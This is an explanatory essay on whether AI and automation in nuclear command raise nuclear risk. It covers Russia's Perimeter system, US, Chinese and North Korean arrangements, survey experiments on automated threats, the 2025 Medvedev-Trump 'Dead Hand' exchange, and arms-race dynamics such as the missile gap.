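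The hardest argument to answer is that AI could speed up research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, presents a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. A decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would be badly out of date before its first deployment.

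Faster research would also produce better decoys and jammers, and seawater would still absorb radio signals. But a navy can update its sonar software in minutes, while a submarine's hull has to last for decades. Predictions that submarines will stay hidden are therefore less certain for 20 years or more than for the next few years.

### What if a government only doubts its submarines?

A government that fears detection may act long before anyone can track its fleet, for example by changing its patrols. Stupples notes that some analysts expect submarines to operate deeper and slower. But going deeper makes it harder to receive a launch order by radio. Russia and China already keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, which requires ships and aircraft that they could use elsewhere.

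A state worried that its submarines could be found might add warheads. To have 100 warheads at sea survive, it needs about 105 if it expects to lose 5 per cent of them, but 200 if it fears losing half. A rival would see the extra warheads and might not believe they were only a precaution. The state could instead rely more on launching its land-based missiles on warning of an attack.

Overconfidence would be dangerous too. A leader who heard that a new system finds 95 per cent of submarines might think a disarming first strike was possible. Even if the system had a 95 per cent chance of finding each boat in a fleet of four, and the attacker sank every boat it found, there would still be almost a one in five chance that at least one boat survived to launch a nuclear retaliation.

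## How do the other nuclear states use automation in nuclear command?

No government has publicly said that it lets a machine order a nuclear attack. The United States is seeking AI for the sensors and analysis that inform a president's decision, and its officials promise to leave the decision to people. China is building the satellites and radars it would need to launch on warning, but there is little public evidence about AI in its nuclear command. North Korean law requires an "automatic" nuclear attack in some circumstances, though "automatic" probably refers to an order given in advance, not to a computer.

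### American answers to decapitation

The United States also feared a decapitation strike during the Cold War, and relied mainly on crewed aircraft to guard against it. From February 1961 to July 1990, the Strategic Air Command kept a command post called Looking Glass in the air at all times, with a general aboard. From 1967, the crew could launch Minuteman missiles by radio if an attack had destroyed the underground launch centres. The Navy's E-6B aircraft can do this today. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, serves as a flying command centre for the president and the defence secretary.

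The United States also had command missiles from 1967 to 1991. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System used a few Minuteman II missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, they would have broadcast a recorded order to the nuclear forces, whose crews would then have had to check it and carry it out. Perimeter's command missiles, by contrast, can launch silo missiles directly.

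The closest American counterpart to Perimeter was a set of permissions that let senior commanders order retaliation if they had lost contact with the national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This is close to the rule in the Russian bunker. Blair wrote in 1993 that the American version had "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". He said such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and he presumed they were still in force.

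People can follow a rule almost as mechanically as a machine. Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2012 show that, until October 1968, standing US instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even a conventional one. Officers would have been carrying out a decision that someone else had made years earlier with a different war in mind.

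The official US position today is that only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead US Strategic Command, answered "Yes" when asked whether the president should be the sole authority for using them. The exchange appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, prepared for an October 2025 hearing. His answer doesn't cover what commanders may do if nobody can reach the president or a successor.

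### What is the United States adding now?

In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that modernising nuclear command, communications and early warning would cost $79 billion over ten years. The estimate covers satellites, aircraft and radios as well as software, so it does not measure spending on AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee expects modernising Air Force nuclear systems, including most of the command network, to take decades.

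After taking command, Correll told a military intelligence conference in Tampa that the first country to use AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command would gain "a profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He wants software that spots signs of change before a human analyst would, and wargaming tools that quickly model possible missions. He also said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, and that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use.

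The promise depends on what counts as a key decision. Ordering a launch obviously counts, but deciding that a track on a screen is a missile might not, even though the limited time for every later decision starts then.

American policy documents differ on the same point. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a provision of the annual defence act, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This wording omits "informing", so a system that passed an unchecked machine assessment to the president might break the first commitment but would be consistent with this part of the second.

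Congress also named early warning networks, strategic communications and planning as areas where AI could help. Chris McGuire, a former US official who proposed a commitment on AI and nuclear decisions in 2021, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI "has to be throughout" the nuclear command system, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. He thinks even this limit might not hold once a nuclear war began, when AI could be making some of the later decisions about nuclear use. The 2022 review made no such exception.

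Most documented projects involve detection. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited companies to propose software that would combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires the software to display data within five seconds of receiving it, with a target of two seconds. The software must also show its reasoning, its confidence and the origin of its data.

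It must also produce displays for human operators and a direct feed to other machines that can "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". The alerts are supposed to work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or full automation. This is the clearest public sign that the Pentagon wants some missile-threat assessments to reach other machines without waiting for a person. But it is only a request for proposals, and an automated workflow could be as harmless as turning a second sensor towards a suspicious object.

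According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software in 2024 to reduce the number of false missile tracks that the US Space Force has to deal with. The software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear AI at the Pentagon is "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. The one current nuclear use they name is protecting the command network from cyberattacks.

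In Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, the warning teams work from about minute 1 to minute 4, so even software that assessed the warning instantly would save only about three minutes. Ground radar wouldn't detect the missiles any sooner, so a president who wanted confirmation from this second sensor would still have to wait until minute 10 at the earliest.

### Is China moving towards launch on warning?

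China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades, China relied on surviving an attack and retaliating later with a small force, which didn't require much early warning. A 2015 government white paper announced plans to improve early warning, command and control, and rapid reaction. Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system.

The most detailed recent account is from one of China's rivals, the United States. In its December 2025 report to Congress on the Chinese military, the Pentagon wrote that China's infrared satellites could reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. It also wrote that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields, and that in December 2024 the Chinese missile force had fired several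 long-range missiles in quick succession. A country that planned to launch on warning would practise firing several silo missiles quickly. This practice is also useful for other kinds of attack, so it is reasonable to infer that China has such a plan, but not certain that it does.

The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, said that China could retaliate after confirming an enemy launch but before the warheads exploded. This would be consistent with a no-first-use policy if the warning was right, but if it was wrong, China would have unintentionally used nuclear weapons first.

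None of this requires AI, since an infrared satellite can raise an alarm using fixed thresholds.

Chinese writing on AI in command is mostly about conventional war. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare", a term military writers use for fighting in which AI helps with everything from reconnaissance to command, was on the horizon. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* described a "virtual commander" that researchers at a Chinese military college had built to replace the human commander in simulated battles. The researchers had to keep it in the laboratory because the Communist Party reserves command of the armed forces for people it has chosen.

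The same rule makes it unlikely that the party would let software order a nuclear launch, though it wouldn't stop leaders from relying on software for advice. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese articles on military AI and found widespread worry about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The articles covered military AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of Chinese views on nuclear command.

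China and the United States said in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call this an agreement, just the same sentence appearing in two accounts of a meeting.

### Does North Korean law hand the launch to a machine?

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on when it would use nuclear weapons. It requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system for the nuclear forces. The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The provision was meant to deter a decapitation strike, which American and South Korean forces had simulated in joint exercises.

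"Automatically" in the North Korean law could mean that a strike needs no new order from Kim Jong Un because he has already approved the plan. This is an ordinary legal use of the word and doesn't imply that a machine would launch the strike. A will, for example, takes effect automatically when somebody dies, but people still have to carry it out. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda said that a senior official might be designated to authorise strikes if Kim is killed, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*.

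The law also sets up a command organisation to help Kim with nuclear decisions. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* predicts that its role will be nominal, because control still belongs to Kim alone. But even a weak organisation of officials could carry out a prepared plan after Kim's death. In April 2024, state media reported a drill to teach units the steps for moving to a nuclear counterattack after an alarm called "Volcano". This also suggests that people would have a role, since units wouldn't need to learn those steps if a computer were going to do everything.

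North Korea could have a secret automatic system, and a simple one would be within its abilities. But there is no public evidence of the sensors and communication links such a system would need, or of any test like the Soviet one in 1984.

The law's trigger condition is more worrying than its use of the word "automatically". The table compares that condition with the Russian rule and the American arrangements Blair described.

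| Arrangement | What has to happen first | Who then orders the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Preliminary command, nuclear explosions and loss of contact with leaders | Officers in a bunker, or the equipment in automatic mode |
| American Cold War delegation | Signs of nuclear explosions and loss of contact with national authorities | Senior commanders |
| North Korean law of 2022 | An attack that puts the nuclear command system in danger | Not stated |

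Unlike the Russian and American rules, the North Korean provision doesn't require nuclear explosions, so a conventional missile landing near a command bunker might be enough to trigger it. It also applies when the command system is only in danger, and somebody has to judge whether it is. Kim could leave that judgment to lower commanders in a crisis, which analysts quoted in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* thought would make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely. Leaving it to a computer programmed with the same vague rule would be no safer.

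### Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel

Britain and France adopted versions of the American human-in-the-loop commitment later in 2022, according to Vaddi. Britain has a low-tech plan for an attack that destroys its government. Each new prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the missile submarines what to do in that case, and the letters stay in safes on board.

India announced in January 2003 that it had approved alternate chains of command for nuclear retaliation "in all eventualities". The announcement did not identify who was in them or mention automation. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, covers only the United States, Russia and China, but suggests that many of its findings about AI risks probably apply to India and Pakistan too. Israel doesn't officially acknowledge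 having nuclear weapons and hasn't explained how it commands them.

### Where is AI likely to enter first?

Machine learning is most likely to be used in sensor analysis, because the work is repetitive, there is a lot of data, and automation is already normal there. In the late 1950s the United States began using a computer network called SAGE to combine data from hundreds of radars and coordinate its defences against Soviet bombers. Engineers can also test sensor-analysis systems on the many real missile launches that take place, but they can't test a launch-decision system in a real nuclear war.

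AI could make missile warnings more reliable. Agahi suggests using it to compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and to detect when strange readings come from a faulty sensor. But interpreting a launch is harder than recognising a missile. A test, an accident and the first shot of a war may look the same from space, and telling them apart depends on political context that isn't in the sensor data.

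Intelligence summaries are probably the next use, since analysts already use chatbots for them in conventional operations. Planning could follow. Vaddi described software that recommends leaving out targets that matter less to the president's objective or that other weapons have already destroyed. A president given three options would still choose among them, but the software would have helped decide which options to exclude.

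Vaddi also imagined a president approving an overall plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would attack their assigned targets without separate approval. He was speculating about the next 30 years, and no American nuclear delivery system works this way now. Because the president would have approved the plan first, a government could truthfully say that a human had made the decision.

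### What would the person at the end see?

An AI error can pass up a chain of command, as happened in 2026. American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes this account to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. One said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

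*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes an error that nobody discovered until military planes were in the air. The people who sent the planes presumably mistook a chatbot's guess for intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to mention the uncertainty in their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

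The incident is also evidence that human checks can work, since officials found the mistake and called off the operation. But they had time to do so because a ship is slow and a commander can turn planes around. In Blair's timeline, a president has about seven minutes to decide on a launch that nobody can reverse.

The ship had no role in nuclear command, but it could easily have affected it. McDonnell and colleagues assume that a major conventional war is the most likely path to nuclear use. If so, an AI error in ordinary intelligence work could help start a crisis in which nuclear commanders have to interpret a warning.

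Software that combines sensor data could also weaken the American practice of waiting for two independent kinds of sensor to agree. Suppose that satellites and radar each give a false confirmation once in 100 ambiguous events. If their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000. Now suppose that the same program processes both sets of data, and that a tenth of each sensor's false confirmations come from a software fault that always affects both at once. If the remaining errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.001 + 0.009², or about once in 925. The president would still see two confirmations, but both would be false almost 11 times as often.

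DIU's requirement that the software show its confidence and the origin of its data is a sensible response, because a duty officer could then notice that two alerts came from the same program. The confidence figure would be harder to trust. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 90 per cent of the days when they give a 90 per cent chance of rain, but there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to check warnings against.

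## Does claiming automatic retaliation make a threat more believable?

Claiming to have an automatic launch system can make a nuclear threat more believable, though probably not by much. In survey experiments, members of the British public thought Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons if a computer would launch them. Members of parliament did not think so, but they still became slightly more willing to give in. Participants read that the system was definitely switched on, whereas a real government would have only its adversary's word and whatever its spies could find out.

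### Why would anyone give up the choice?

Suppose a country seizes some territory and threatens nuclear war if anyone tries to take it back. If its opponents have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, carrying out the threat would be suicidal. The opponents know this, so they may ignore the threat.

A state can make the threat credible by giving up the choice not to retaliate. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer would work the same way, because a program follows its rule even if the result is the country's own destruction.

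A threat to retaliate can be hard to believe because firing back saves nobody once enemy warheads have landed, and a surviving leader might see no point in it. Perimeter mainly addresses a different problem, which is whether anyone could still retaliate after a decapitation strike. A system that retaliated without a human decision would address both problems.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to develop the theory of such threats, argued that a country can also make a "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the fall would kill both. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger.

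A threat may work even if defying it adds only a small risk of nuclear war. Let *B* be what a country gains by defying the threat, *D* its loss in a nuclear war, and *p* the amount by which defiance raises the chance of that war. Defiance is worthwhile only if *B* is greater than *pD*, so the country should give in when *p* is above *B*/*D*. If *D* is 100 times *B*, the country should give in when defiance raises the chance of war by more than 1 percentage point.

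Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took automatic retaliation to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer wired to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth, which would set them off if the United States came under attack and which nobody could stop. Kahn meant it as a thought experiment rather than a proposal. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he invented it to dramatise the flaws in the orthodox view that any nuclear war would be instant, automatic and all-out.

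Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents and controllable, according to a summary from the Hudson Institute, which he co-founded. The doomsday machine is not controllable. Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* reproduces a passage in which he accepted that the machine would give deterrence the best chance of working, but rejected it because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Even if leaders could control it, Kahn doubted that governments would spend billions of dollars to give a few people that much power over the whole world.

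Perimeter is far less extreme, even in automatic mode, because it can launch only the missiles that have survived an attack.

### Why did the Soviet Union keep Perimeter secret?

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine and plans to announce it the following Monday. A rogue American general sends bombers before then, and the machine goes off without having deterred anyone. Announcing it might not have been enough, because an adversary must also believe that the machine works, that it is switched on, and that its owner can't or won't switch it off.

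The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret, for reasons that are unclear. The most convincing explanation is that the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, which didn't require the Americans to know about it. Secrecy would also have protected the command missiles, since an enemy who understood them could have planned to jam their signals. And the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so American planners already had good reason to think a first strike would be dangerous, even without knowing about Perimeter.

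Some Soviet officials may have understood the commitment argument. Oleg Belyakov's 1985 memorandum seems to envisage telling the adversary about the fully automated system, whereas the system with officers in the bunker stayed secret. The theory would predict this, but the evidence is only one phrase in one document.

North Korea publicized its 2022 law on "automatic" nuclear strikes. If the aim is to deter a decapitation strike, publicizing the law makes sense whether or not a machine has any part in launching the retaliation.

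### What did the Estonia experiments find?

No government is known to have openly switched on an automatic launch system to coerce another. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the published version of *Out of the Loop*, instead reports three survey experiments about an imaginary crisis.

The scenario is set in 2030, when Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin is still in power. He warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. In the vaguest version, he doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the two explicit versions, he says that Russia will respond to the first sign of such an attack by launching at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries.

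In one explicit version of the threat, Putin keeps the decision to launch, while in the other, Russia's "artificial intelligence systems" launch automatically when early-warning sensors detect NATO's attack. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and the automated one adds that the system is on.

The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents from the British public, about 400 for each explicit threat. Those who read about the automated threat thought Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the red line. Their estimates were 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those of respondents who read that Putin kept the decision. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent).

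In the second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to give in was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 MPs read both explicit versions, worded as in the second survey, in random order. The table gives their average answers, which Schwartz and Horowitz reported in 2025.

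| Question | Vague warning | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use even if NATO doesn't cross it | No figure | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to how likely the MPs thought a nuclear attack was, but it reduced support for crossing the line by about nine percentage points, equivalent to ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. Mentioning nuclear weapons at all made the threat more believable to them, but only by about four points. The public reacted more strongly. In the first survey, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat.

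The MPs' answers fit poorly with the commitment argument, which holds that automation works by making the threat more believable. The MPs became more willing to give in without believing the threat more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when facing an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, and so acted cautiously, or that they may have thought a computer would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Even in the first public survey, credibility explained only somewhat more than a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to give in.

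The answers about accidents also give no sign that automation made giving in more attractive. Giving in is attractive only if it reduces the risk of nuclear war. With Putin in control, the MPs put that risk at 38.5 per cent if NATO crossed the line and 26.3 per cent if it didn't, so giving in would reduce it by 12.2 points. With the automated system, giving in would reduce it by 10.9 points. The difference is too small to mean much.

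The first public survey shows the same pattern. Automation raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by over 13 points, about as much as it raised the perceived risk of crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a target might back down for fear of an accident. Backing down for that reason would make sense only if Russia then switched the machine off.

A survey also can't reproduce a crisis. The respondents had nothing at stake and no advisers or allies to consult, and most MPs are not nuclear specialists. More importantly, the scenario told them that the system existed and was switched on, which is what a real government would find hardest to establish. The automated version mentioned AI and automatic launch together, so the results can't show whether people would have reacted differently to a machine that followed fixed rules without AI.

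Schwartz and Horowitz cite research on real crises by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept their presence. India fought back and regained most of the ground. The case shows how much a target may be willing to risk, but it doesn't rule out that automation makes a threat more believable, because Pakistan had not automated its threat.

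Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries not to build such systems.

### What happened when Medvedev mentioned the Dead Hand?

On 28 July 2025 Donald Trump gave Putin 10 or 12 days to agree to a ceasefire in Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev replied on X that each new ultimatum was a step towards war with the United States, according to Meduza's *‘A step towards war’* (2025). On 31 July Trump called Medvedev a "failed former President" who was "entering very dangerous territory".

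A few hours later Medvedev wrote on Telegram, in Meduza's translation, that Trump should remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be. He added a laughing emoji. The version from the Russian state news agency TASS, in *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of ‘walking dead’* (2025), has a dead hand that "doesn't exist in nature". In neither version did Medvedev say that Perimeter was switched on or what would set it off, so his menacing joke was not a commitment of the kind that Schelling or Kahn described.

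On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two "Nuclear Submarines" to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were "more than just that". Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025) dates the Dead Hand post to the same morning, but TASS had reported it the day before. *Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines in Row With Russia* (Smith, Volskyi and Lukovenko, 2025) notes that Trump didn't say which remark had prompted the order, where the submarines were going, or whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. He later told Newsmax that they were "closer to Russia" (Petrenko and Bondarieva, *Trump*, 2025).

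Analysts disagree about which type of submarine moved. All American submarines are nuclear-powered, but only the 14 ballistic-missile submarines carry nuclear weapons. *Trump Moves “Nuclear” Subs*, written by Park and Mark Cancian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that these were almost certainly attack submarines. A missile submarine wouldn't need to move, because it could hit Moscow from its home port in Georgia in less than half an hour.

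Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, thinks Trump's announcement was a carefully written and useful warning, and that he probably meant missile submarines. Kavanagh (2025), in *Trump’s submarine threat will prolong war in Ukraine*, suspects that little or nothing changed. Park's argument about range is persuasive, but outsiders can't check any of these accounts. Heather Williams, in CSIS's *What Trump’s Submarine Threat and Russia’s INF Exit Really Mean*, calls the announcement "cheap talk", meaning a signal that requires little of the sender.

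The episode shows that a mention of the Dead Hand can quickly become part of a public quarrel involving nuclear forces. It isn't clear that the mention caused Trump's order, because he referred to "statements" in the plural and Medvedev had also talked about war. Trump immediately responded with a threat of his own, so the episode doesn't show that invoking automatic retaliation makes an opponent back down. His deadline passed without the threatened sanctions on Russia, and he met Putin in Alaska on 15 August, but there is no sign that Medvedev's joke influenced either outcome.

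### Could the claim be a bluff?

A government could claim to have an automatic system without building one. If the claim brings an advantage, bluffing is tempting because it avoids the risk of a malfunction. Schwartz and Horowitz note that states are very unlikely to share the source code that might prove the claim. A demonstration would help only a little. The Soviet test of 1984 showed that a command missile could relay a launch order, but no test flight can show that leaders would be unable to stop the system in a war.

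Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a country has an automatic system, and that a country with one would always announce it, while a country without one would bluff half the time. The announcement should then raise the adversary's estimate only to about 9.5 per cent. If countries without a system bluffed only a tenth of the time, the estimate would rise to about 34 per cent. The claim is therefore more persuasive if lying has serious consequences for the liar. Leaders caught lying will find it harder to make their next threat believable, but this matters less to a leader who is losing a war and may never make another.

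Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the adversary doesn't have to be certain. By the simple calculation above, even an extra 5 per cent risk of nuclear war would be more than enough reason to give in. But the same calculation applies to any nuclear threat, automated or not. It also leaves out a reason to resist, since a government that gave in to every small risk would invite more threats.

Repeated threats may also lose their force. In November 2026 Medvedev wrote in a law journal that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, according to *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026). Russia had not launched one, and Medvedev explained that it analyses all the factors and considers whether its response would be proportionate to the damage. His explanation may be reassuring, but it is the opposite of a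 commitment to automatic retaliation, because it shows adversaries that Russia's leaders still have a choice.

### What if nobody can stop it?

Leaders need to be able to turn an automatic system off to correct a mistake, but an off switch makes the system less convincing because an adversary may defy the threat and expect them to use it.

The risk of a mistaken launch could outweigh the benefit even if the machine deterred every deliberate attack. Suppose that without the machine a country faces a 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear attack each year. If the machine removed that risk but had a 0.2 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake, it would double the country's yearly risk of nuclear war.

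The danger also depends on what triggers the system. Perimeter's rule at least requires nuclear explosions. The system in the Estonia scenario would respond to conventional missiles and aircraft in the middle of a war, so it would have to identify who had fired a missile and at whom, perhaps within minutes. A government that wants to use an automatic threat to hold captured territory needs a trigger this sensitive because it is trying to prevent a conventional counter-attack.

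Commitment also fails if both sides try it. If both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve. Two countries with automatic systems could likewise find themselves unable to back down, especially if each had kept its system secret until the crisis began.

### What if the other side reads the threat differently?

The chicken story depends on both drivers understanding what they see. But Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and Western countries mean different things by deterrence. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" continues in peace and war and combines military and non-military pressure. A Russian official might therefore mention the Dead Hand as part of this routine pressure, and an American official might take it as a warning about an imminent decision.

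Zatsepina worries that AI tools built on one country's assumptions would misread another country's signals. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what software Russia's nuclear forces use.

The 2025 exchange ended calmly despite these differences. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov urged caution about nuclear rhetoric and said that American submarines were always on alert anyway (Shelton, 2025, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*). Lavikainen attributes this restraint partly to a Russian fear of being drawn into reacting rashly. But neither government had much reason to expect an imminent attack from the other, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would interpret each other's threats during a war.

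A leader's claim to have given a computer control of nuclear weapons would be especially easy to misread. Leaders are usually reluctant to give up personal control of these weapons, which is a reason to suspect a bluff. But Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim might be more believable from an autocrat known to distrust the armed forces, because he might prefer to rely on a machine rather than a general. Intelligence analysts who agree that Putin trusts almost nobody could still disagree about whether he would let a computer make the launch decision.

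## Do claims that cannot be checked drive an arms race?

An unverified claim can contribute to an arms race, because a government that thinks a weapon might exist may pay for protection against it. The best historical example is the "missile gap" of around 1960, when a false belief about Soviet missiles helped speed up an American build-up. But unverified claims explain only a small part of today's competition in nuclear weapons and military AI. There is no public evidence that any government has bought anything because it believes AI controls Perimeter.

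### What counts as an arms race?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. Paul Scharre, who applies this definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), reports that Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and said that growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25.

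The security dilemma is a broader idea, which Robert Jervis described in 1978 as the problem that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. If a country builds a missile shield only to protect its cities, its rival may fear that the country could now strike first and shoot down the rival's few surviving missiles. The political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't always a mistake, since it may also deter the rival. But if the rival responds, both countries may end up poorer and no safer.

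The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* describes RAND Corporation workshops on how AI might affect nuclear risk by 2040. Many of the AI experts doubted that the technology would be good enough by then to matter much in nuclear decisions. The nuclear strategists replied that it could matter even if it didn't work, as long as an adversary thought it did.

### When is it worth paying for protection?

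Suppose a country claims to have a new weapon, and its rival can spend 10 on a countermeasure that would prevent a loss of 200 if the claim is true. If the rival's planner thinks the claim has probability *p* of being true, the expected saving is 200*p*. A planner who weighs only these amounts buys the countermeasure when 200*p* is greater than 10, or when *p* is above 5 per cent, and so would buy it even if 94 per cent sure that the claim was false.

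If a country falsely claims to have a weapon, a rival that cannot check the claim may build a real countermeasure. The first country's planners will see the countermeasure, wonder what it is for and weigh the same risk of not responding, so a false claim can leave both sides with more weapons.

The claim doesn't need to be very believable either. If countries with the weapon always announce it and half of those without it bluff, an announcement raises a planner's estimate that a country has the weapon from 3 per cent to about 5.8 per cent, which is enough to justify buying the countermeasure. But with these numbers, the claim changes the decision only if the planner started between about 2.6 and 5 per cent. A planner who started at 6 per cent would have bought the countermeasure anyway, and one who started at 1 per cent still wouldn't buy it. This is one reason it is hard to show that a claim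 caused a purchase.

The calculation also leaves out several factors. If the rival's purchase would provoke a response that cost the rival another 20, the threshold would rise to 15 per cent. If the countermeasure worked only half the time, the original threshold would double to 10 per cent. It may also be cheaper to wait and find out whether the claim is true.

### What did the missile gap lead to?

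After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles within three or four years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In March 1961, as president, he asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris missile submarine program and double production capacity for Minuteman missiles.

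By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped reduce the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The American build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines.

The false belief doesn't explain all of this. President Eisenhower had started both programmes before Kennedy took office, and Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap. The belief probably explains the haste of 1961 better than the final number of missiles, since the government approved many of them after it knew the truth. Khrushchev's boasts also backfired, leaving the Soviet Union to spend the rest of the decade trying to catch up with a larger American force.

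### How did missile defence lead to Poseidon?

Russia presents Poseidon as a response to American missile defence. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had strictly limited such defences so that each side could be confident that it could retaliate. When the United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the treaty, Vladimir Putin warned that Russia would develop nuclear weapons that don't follow a ballistic path, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons* reported that in March 2018 he presented several of these weapons, including Poseidon, as the result of work since the American withdrawal.

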